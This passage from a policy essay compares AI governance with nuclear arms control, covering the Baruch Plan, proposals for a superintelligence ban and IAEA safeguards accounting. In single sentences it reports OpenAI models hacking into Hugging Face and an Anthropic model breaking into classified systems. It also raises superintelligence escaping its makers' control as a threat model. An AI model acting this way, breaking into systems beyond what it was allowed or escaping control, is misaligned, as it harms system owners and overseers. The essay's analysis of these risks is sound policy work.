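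These criteria make the review a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but not to how many accept it, because a critic who dismissed it in a few pages would probably not have qualified.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These studies look at the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control. Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because their secrets would leak and rivals close behind would leave them little time.
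- **International security.** One group of researchers combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model here, although most of the works that discuss it also stress its limits.
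- **Safety rules within a country.** Researchers compare AI with nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines. Hatz finds this group the most optimistic, since it builds on methods that regulators already use.

Her main finding is that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which also help them say exactly where AI differs. They draw warnings from what failed. They also find precedents for bold proposals. In the 1940s, serious people discussed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international body, which makes it easier to propose something similar for AI. She argues that critics who list differences between the technologies therefore miss much of the comparison's value.

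### The case against the comparison

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, argue against using the nuclear model for AI. They say that AI has no input like uranium that its holders can keep from others, and that it is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. They add that even if a model did help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, so would a larger supply of people with physics doctorates, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons.

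The comparison with doctorates is weak because a university needs years to train one physicist, while a company can offer the same model to millions of people in a day. The objection about generality is stronger, but it applies mainly to controls on AI as a whole. A government could restrict the few most capable models and leave translation software alone. Musk made a similar distinction between superintelligence and programs that manage a calendar.

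Their other objection is that AI and nuclear weapons differ in how they gain strategic value. A state either has the bomb or does not, and even one old, crude bomb changes how every other state must treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much that first weapon matters. The value of AI rises by degrees as the models improve, like that of combustion engines or electricity.

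Horowitz and Kahn overstate the contrast on the nuclear side. If only the first bomb counted, the United States and the Soviet Union would not have built tens of thousands more. Still, the first bomb matters far more than the thousandth, and so far no AI model has made a comparable difference to the country that built it. Non-proliferation aims to stop states from getting that first bomb. If AI has no similar threshold, a government can only keep its rivals further behind, and they accept that export controls can do this for a while.

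They also concede that superintelligence might make AI an all-or-nothing technology by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This concession matters more in late 2026 than when they made it, because a company whose models speed up its own research, as OpenAI expects its models to do, could pull away from the rest. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security institute at Stanford University, rejects all-or-nothing thinking about AI. It instead compares AI with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways.

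Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. They write that both pose catastrophic risks, have civilian and military uses, give great powers an advantage and have led to arms races. But AI is general-purpose, decentralised, often openly available, led by private companies and rapidly getting cheaper, and it has not yet caused mass deaths. They consider the differences more significant than the similarities.

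They are right not to decide by counting the differences, since some hardly matter. For instance, AI can resemble human intelligence, but that doesn't make a data centre harder to find. They also list that AI "isn't highly regulated", which is hardly a reason not to regulate it. Open availability is much more serious, because once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove many of the built-in safeguards with a little extra training.

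Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. An AI model has no such line, because the same model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that states had to negotiate it. The physics supports her, since uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent even though its properties don't change abruptly there. France also extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in power stations. Governments could negotiate a line for AI too, and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is an early attempt. However, an inspector can measure enrichment directly, while the number of operations only roughly indicates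 what a model can do.

Some critics of the comparison argue that the IAEA itself has failed. If so, there would be no success to copy, however similar the technologies were. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and watching for violations.

### How far Hatz's reply succeeds

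Hatz is right about concepts and bold options. An analyst can use deterrence theory to ask whether two rivals would leave each other's data centres alone, without assuming that data centres are like missiles. And a proposal that governments debated in 1946 is harder to dismiss today, whatever AI is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this use of analogy, as an aid to discovery, from its use to support a conclusion. An analogy used for discovery does not need close similarity, but it also proves nothing about AI. It can suggest questions and possible policies, but researchers still have to find out whether those suit AI.

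Hatz's point is weaker for warnings. Ord's warning about leaks is an argument by analogy: spies got into the Manhattan Project, so they would get into an AI company. It works only if AI companies share the features that let spies into the wartime laboratories. They probably do, since many employees know valuable secrets that foreign governments want, but that is a claim about similarity. Hatz accepts that even her three uses benefit from some similarity.

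Her claim that a failed comparison can teach something is better supported. Researchers who worked out why inspectors could not track software the way they track uranium concluded that controlling chips might be more feasible.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly object to copying non-proliferation outright, and none of this answers that objection. They say that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that domestic governance of AI is more urgent than international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The order of events supports them, since Congress passed its first atomic law eleven years before the IAEA existed.

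Hatz also repeats a caution from other researchers that nuclear history is a single case that took place during the Cold War, so nobody can be sure which features of the technology made its controls work. Comparing several technologies helps with this problem.

### What other technologies suggest

Klyman and Piliero favour comparisons in which states limited how they used a technology rather than who had it. Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet warships had to follow rules when they met at sea, and under the Outer Space Treaty a state is responsible for what its companies do in space. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal business secrets by hacking, and Klyman and Piliero would like a similar pledge on using AI to influence public opinion abroad. But hackers can hide more easily than a warship that comes too close, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China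 of breaking the 2015 pledge. An AI influence campaign would probably be at least as hard to trace as hacking.

Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, makes the broadest comparison. His *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He counts nuclear governance as a partial success. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave up its arsenal.

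The American government paid for the early internet but let engineers and companies run it. They set standards through open discussion, and the government handed over its main network to private operators in 1995. Vermeer considers this close to a best case for private leadership, but the internet's founders faced no obvious threat to human life. The government also lost some control. Engineers at the internet's standards body refused when it asked them to change the protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept messages.

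He uses encryption as a warning. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop academics from spreading strong new codes. It failed to get their public funding cut off, and it warned the organisers of a scientific conference that they might be breaking arms-export law. After an outcry, the NSA began talking to universities in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. The government kept treating strong encryption as a munition and restricting its export until about 2000. Determined users got it anyway, and American software companies lost sales. The weak codes they had built for export left security holes that researchers were still finding decades later.

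In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain genetic engineering experiments because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming them. The community was small and the question was mostly technical. Agreement was harder to reach on editing human embryos, which raised ethical questions and involved more money and people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers who knew of his work had not stopped him.

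Vermeer's summary of the four technologies appears below, with a column added for frontier AI.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, but governments disagree about their size |
| Dual-use | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Costly to compete in | yes | less and less | no | no | yes to train, no to run a copy |
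| Physical things to control | yes | yes | no | yes | chips and data centres, but not weights |

Vermeer would govern AI differently depending on its risks and how hard it is to build. He considers nuclear governance a useful guide if AI is dual-use, carries serious risks, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. If the risks are minimal, he would follow the approach used to govern the internet. If the risks are serious but almost anyone can build the technology, he suggests something closer to the governance of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. He also warns against repeating the mistakes made with encryption.

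Frontier AI meets most of the conditions for being governed like nuclear technology. Armed forces and ordinary businesses use the same models. The risks are too serious for the hands-off approach taken with the internet, as OpenAI found when its models hacked into Hugging Face. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the largest AI data centres draw several times as much power as the 100-megawatt site that Musk gave as an example of one visible from space.

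The missing condition is agreement about the risk. Vermeer thinks such agreement may matter more than anything else in bringing rivals together. He wrote in 2024 that descriptions of AI catastrophes were less detailed than those of nuclear war. Governments still disagreed about the risk when they debated it in the Security Council in September 2026.

Vermeer's condition about cost covers use as well as development, and frontier AI meets the condition on use only temporarily. A model is expensive to acquire as long as its developer keeps the weights secure, but the best models with freely downloadable weights are only some months behind the leaders. A capability that at first suits nuclear-style control can therefore become widely accessible within a year, and for widely accessible technologies Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering. Nuclear-style controls could give governments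 those months to prepare, for instance by repairing software flaws that the new models can find, but could not take a capability back once anyone can download it.

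## International ownership: the Baruch Plan and its AI counterparts

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The authority would have owned or controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The offer failed within the year, but people who want something similar for AI still refer to it.

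### How international ownership would have worked

The idea came from five consultants whom the State Department asked in January 1946 to study the control of atomic energy. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. They started from the solution most people had in mind, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and after seven weeks concluded unanimously that it would not work.

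The consultants doubted that inspecting nationally owned plants would be enough, mainly because making reactor fuel and making bombs share most of their steps. Inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. A single nationally owned enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. The consultants also expected inspectors to fall behind the science, which would leave them unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. They thought few good scientists would want a career of looking for bad faith, and that each country's fear that its neighbours were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

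They proposed to change who owned the plants:

1. Start from uranium. No other natural material can sustain a chain reaction by itself, so whoever controls uranium controls the technology.
2. Divide nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. Mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and studying explosives are dangerous. Small research reactors, medical isotopes and some power reactors are safe.
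3. Give a new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, sole charge of everything dangerous. Governments and companies may do the rest under licence, with fuel that they lease from the authority.
4. Spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries.
5. Let the authority do its own research, even on bombs, so that it can move the line between safe and dangerous as the science changes.

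International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. Finding an enrichment plant is little evidence of cheating if governments may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but if only the authority may do so, any other plant is a breach, whatever its owner intends. Barnard and colleagues called such a breach a "danger signal" and wanted it to come early enough for other countries to respond. They did not expect the authority to defend its plants by force, but if a government seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.

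The plan relied on optimistic engineering. Its safe power reactors needed "denatured" fuel, which contains an isotope added to make it unusable in bombs. Other scientists criticised this reliance at the time, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also consider it misguided in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these proposals written with AI in mind. A cheat would have to enrich diluted uranium-235 again, but nobody has found a practical way to denature plutonium. The safe reactors also depended on fuel from dangerous ones, so about half of all nuclear power would have come from plants that the authority owned. Governments would have given up a large part of an industry that many people expected to supply cheap electricity.

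### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their proposal. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

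| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The authority does it | The authority controls supplies, but private companies may mine | Stays in national hands |
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Stay in national hands |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls and punishments are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
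| Punishment | Other countries respond as they see fit | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the veto remains |

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said in the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. The audience was warm, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the no-veto clause unrealistic. The clause was also nearly useless because, as Acheson and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war over it with or without a vote. Baruch emphasized the clause so much in public that he had little room to drop it.

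Baruch changed the earlier plan less than it seems by putting American disarmament last. The consultants had not said when the United States should stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee stressed that nothing in their plan required it to stop at the outset. Baruch specified that it would stop only after international controls were working. Gromyko wanted disarmament to come first. Smith (1946), a telegram to Washington, relayed his proposal to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. Because Gromyko would have left the plants in national hands, the United States would have given up its bombs in return for little more than promises.

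At the end of December 1946 the commission voted 10 to 0 for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, so everyone understood the abstentions as a refusal. Talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Historians have no shortage of explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were more causes than it needed.

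Distrust is the easiest to document. The wartime allies had fallen out over Poland, Romania and Germany, and then over Iran. In February 1946, a month before the consultants finished, news of Soviet atomic spies reduced American support for sharing anything. By mid-1946 Truman had lost interest, and in 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to leave the talks. There is less evidence from Moscow, but it is consistent with this. Stalin fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks carefully, though he did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

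*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, instead stresses governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The Soviet Union had good reason to be reluctant. Foreign geologists free to travel anywhere could have found targets for a preventive attack, which several American generals then favoured. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international authority would in practice be American, and the United States and its allies did dominate the UN. But sovereignty cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1987 Moscow agreed to let American inspectors into its missile sites. By then it had thousands of warheads and much less to fear from inspection.

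Secrecy limited debate within the American government about how long its nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Few people could challenge his estimate because it depended partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and the scientists who gave much shorter estimates could not argue their case freely. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to hurry to trade away the monopoly.

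Domestic politics helped harden the American position between March and June 1946. To satisfy Congress, Truman handed the policy to Bernard Baruch, whose chosen advisers knew little about atomic matters. Meanwhile the scientists, who were the plan's most active supporters, spent much of the year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Even without these problems, the Soviet Union might still have rejected the earlier version.

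That version already had the fault that critics find in Baruch's plan, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal its uranium at the start while the United States went on making bombs and could still withdraw. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained about this, and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Barnard and colleagues had also put the survey of raw materials first, and they assured American readers that if their plan collapsed halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a study that Hatz reviewed, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to react the same way to any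 AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

I think that warning, though limited, is well supported, because the American text and the Soviet complaint are consistent about who would have been exposed.

But a fairer order of steps would probably not have produced a treaty. Stalin wanted a bomb, and when only one of two sides has the weapon, one of them has to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan merely moved that risk to the Americans.

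### Joint AI laboratories

The mildest AI counterpart is a shared laboratory like CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954, whose members share its costs and machines. A CERN for AI would need money, computing power and researchers from governments, but joining would leave no country vulnerable, because none would have to close a laboratory or hand over a model. The shared laboratory would control very little, however, because companies could keep training frontier models outside it. If it published all its results, as CERN does, it would also spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

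Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter version in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level abilities.) The consortium, which is close to the Atomic Development Authority, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would forbid all other such work. The leading companies, most of them American, would have to give up the most, and do so near the start, which avoids the Baruch Plan's flaw. But the leading country has little reason to accept, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left political feasibility aside.

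*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, describes a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Companies would give up their independence in frontier development, and allies would accept American leadership in return for access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single state. He also expected training to become too expensive for almost any company, as he thought it could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030. So far the leading companies have raised the money without a joint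 project, which weakens their reason to join one.

Under Belfield's plan, China would join last, when the allied project was at its strongest. China would not have to reveal anything beforehand, as the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to do with its uranium, but it would be asked to accept terms from a weaker position. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If that is right, a larger allied lead could make agreement with China harder, because the offer would be less like a bargain between equals.

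Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) return to the consultants' original idea. According to Hatz, they admit that international control would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may need something on that scale. In an AI version, governments would presumably hand the largest training sites to an international body, which alone could train frontier models.

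A large data centre outside international control would be a much weaker danger signal than an enrichment plant would have been in 1946. Almost nobody had a commercial reason to enrich uranium then, so an authority could have taken over all enrichment. A large AI data centre may be used to train a forbidden model or to answer ordinary customers' questions, and the two uses look much alike from outside. The international body would have to either own every large data centre, including those that businesses already depend on, or send inspectors to find out what each one was being used for. The consultants designed their plan to avoid that kind of inspection. Spreading the sites among countries would also help less. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still need time to make a bomb, but one that copied a model's weights could use them almost at once, perhaps without anyone noticing.

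Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a treaty led by the United States and China. Guerreschi is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump, and he notes that Trump was born on the day of Baruch's speech. Baruch's may be the better name to use in Washington, but it is a poor one to use in Beijing, because his version of the plan asked the least of the United States in the early stages.

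### Treaties to ban superintelligence

Other campaigners want to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems, whoever would own them. Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, makes this case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion. Some reposts wrongly credit the essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who has a column there.

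Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international agreement. Each member would prevent development on its own territory, and together they would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. He thinks members could monitor compliance because advanced AI needs rare chips and data centres that use as much power as small cities. He does not think this will last, because better algorithms and chips may shrink the resources needed within a few years until nobody can monitor them.

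The order of concessions is better than in 1946. No country has to hand over anything it already owns, and the leader could bind itself first. A ceiling on capability also favours whichever country is behind, since it can keep improving until it reaches the ceiling while the leader has to wait there. A ban that worked would therefore gradually erase the leader's advantage, whereas Baruch's plan would have preserved the American lead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the superpowers might have reached a deal more easily in 1946 if they had been equally strong. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946.

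It is unclear whether the leader would agree. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book whose authors expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argues that any government that understood the threat would want to sign. It notes that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them. Miotti similarly observes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence would have to stop countries from building it, not just from using it, and international law did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

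The better argument is that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would give its owner no advantage. Stalin could expect a Soviet bomb to make him safer. If a superintelligence would escape its makers' control and kill everyone, no government would gain by building one, so none would have an incentive to cheat. This argument works only if governments believe the danger is real. If they think they have a fair chance of keeping control, they will see an enormous advantage in building one and will again have a reason to cheat. Trump's claim that whoever masters AI first wins suggests that he is not yet convinced of the danger.

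A ban also needs a limit that inspectors can recognise. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a treaty would have to stop development somewhere short of it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on one such treaty, defends a halt partly because racing ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. Setting the compute limit lower gives more warning of a breach but also forbids more of the useful AI, and members would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to do more with less compute.

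### Does a shock widen what is possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is extremely disruptive and international politics is already in upheaval. Both conditions held in the months after Hiroshima. By December 1945 Stalin had agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and by June 1946 the United States was officially offering to give up its nuclear monopoly, steps that are hard to imagine either country taking two years earlier.

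The shock of the bomb changed what governments would discuss more than what they would sign. When Baruch spoke, less than a year after Hiroshima, Truman's interest was already fading, and the great powers had agreed only on a place to negotiate. The bomb also arrived at the end of a world war, when governments were founding the United Nations and rebuilding much of the world's economy, so nobody can tell how much of their openness came from the weapon itself.

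Shocks can also make people more aggressive. In the late 1940s, some generals, newspaper columnists and, by one listener's account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The United States responded to another shock, the first Soviet test in 1949, by developing the hydrogen bomb.

AI had a smaller shock in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The American government set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, then used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's. Both measures were national, and the export controls treated other countries as a danger rather than as partners. Writing in *Artificial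 Intelligence and Global Security* in June, Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

A worse incident might change more minds, though governments could easily disagree about its cause and blame one another. Campaigners who hope to use such an incident can work out the order of concessions now, before anyone knows which country will be ahead when it happens. That is an advantage over the consultants of 1946, who could not discuss the bomb publicly until after Hiroshima and then had seven weeks to write a plan.

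## Inspection: how nuclear safeguards work and what an AI agency could check

After the 1946 plans failed, governments kept their nuclear plants and let inspectors in, an arrangement that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had thought would not work. The IAEA now checks civilian nuclear sites worldwide through accounting, monitoring and visits, together called safeguards. People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" usually have these inspections in mind. Inspectors could do the same job for AI only if there is something in AI that they can count.

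### From declaration to the Security Council

The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how the inspections work, how often they have failed and whether something similar could verify a treaty on AI. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

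A country starts by declaring to the IAEA where its nuclear facilities are, how they are laid out and how much uranium and plutonium each one holds, and it reports again as material moves. Baker thinks even false declarations help, because they give inspectors specific claims to check. For example, Syria told the agency that it had bought a mineral called barite to shield hospital treatment rooms from radiation, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had bombed four years earlier was very likely an undeclared Syrian reactor.

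Inspectors then measure the material. Much of this work is simple, such as counting items, reading serial numbers, weighing containers and holding radiation detectors against them. They check many containers roughly and a random sample precisely, which gives them a good chance of noticing either a large loss from a few containers or small losses from many. They visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and make some visits at random times. A full stocktaking at a large plant can take ten inspectors two weeks.

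Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera has recorded nobody opening it, inspectors can rely on the last measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

Inspectors also send laboratories small samples of the declared material, to confirm that it is what the operator says, and cloths they have wiped over walls and equipment. Enriching uranium scatters particles too small to see, and a laboratory can tell from a few of them how enriched the uranium was.

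If the figures still do not add up, the agency asks the country to explain, measures again and may request a special inspection. The last step is a political decision by the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two years, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw its technical help. Baker points out that the board can report a country merely because inspectors cannot confirm that it is complying, without proof of a weapons programme. In practice, the board tends to wait for clear evidence of a serious violation.

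### Significant quantities and missing plutonium

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the less enriched uranium that power stations use, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because it would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. Critics think all these figures are too high.

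To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use a sum that any shopkeeper would recognise:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 45 kg and finds 103 kg in its stores at the end. Then

100 + 50 − 45 − 103 = 2 kg.

The plant should have 105 kg of plutonium and is 2 kg short, a quarter of a significant quantity. That doesn't mean someone took it, because plutonium powder sticks to pipes and filters, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The difference between the expected and measured amounts is almost never exactly zero, and sometimes it is negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

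These errors become serious at large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error in measuring that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, a plant with no missing plutonium will show an apparent loss of more than 80 kg about one year in six. Inspectors who raised the alarm every time would soon lose credibility, but with a higher threshold they would miss larger losses.

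Japan had this trouble at Tokai, an older and much smaller plant. In 2003 it disclosed that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than the incoming fuel should have contained, a gap of about 3 percent. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of what was in the fuel. Nobody showed that any plutonium had gone to a weapon, but the accounts could not rule it out with a gap that size.

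The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of the most sensitive material. At a plant the size of Rokkasho, it cannot meet that target by bookkeeping alone. Inspectors also calculate the material balance more often, divide the plant into smaller areas and depend heavily on cameras and permanently installed instruments. Most countries have no such plant. Their fuel arrives at power stations in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count without any measurement error.

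### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

The original safeguards covered only the sites that a country declared, which was a larger gap than any measurement error. Iraq, a member of the NPT, let inspectors into its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme in other buildings, some of them next door. The IAEA discovered how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Years later, Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

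The diplomats who negotiated the first safeguards agreements had knowingly left this gap. According to the experts Baker cites, the diplomats expected national intelligence services to find any secret plant, thought most countries incapable of building one, and believed no government would let inspectors roam freely. The IAEA also had no good way to look for secret plants. Some of these assumptions were reasonable in 1970, but the agreements were hard to change once the assumptions stopped being true.

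Inspections worked better in North Korea in 1992. The country had declared separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and measured their americium. Freshly separated plutonium contains none, but one form of plutonium slowly decays into it, so the amount shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations in different years, and therefore more plutonium than North Korea had admitted. American satellite pictures also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors had detected the false declaration, but governments failed to stop the programme despite years of negotiation, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

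The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol largely because of Iraq. A country that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and they may take samples elsewhere in the country to resolve a suspicion. Joining is voluntary. In 2021 the protocol was in force in 132 states that also had the older agreement. The IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities.

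Baker judges the overall record favourably. No country has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT, and none is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. However, seven members without nuclear weapons pursued them. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that inspectors working under the older agreements did not detect. The lack of known diversion from declared sites may mean that inspections deter it, or only that governments with secret sites don't need to divert material from declared ones. Both are probably true, since a secret plant is an expensive alternative for a country that already has a legal one.

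The Additional Protocol has had few serious tests. Baker found only one country, Iran, that pursued weapons while applying it. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three undeclared Iranian sites and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Foreign governments had told them where to look for at least some of these sites, as they had in Syria and North Korea. An inspection agency seems to be good at confirming a suspicion in a way that other countries will believe, but much worse at detecting suspicious activity on its own.

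### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors need access to verify anything. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let the IAEA back into any of the bombed sites since. The agency estimates that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

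The United States, Britain, France and Germany told that meeting that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the stock. Continuity of knowledge means the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and recordings that lets inspectors rely on what they established earlier. Once that chain breaks, they have to find and measure the material again.

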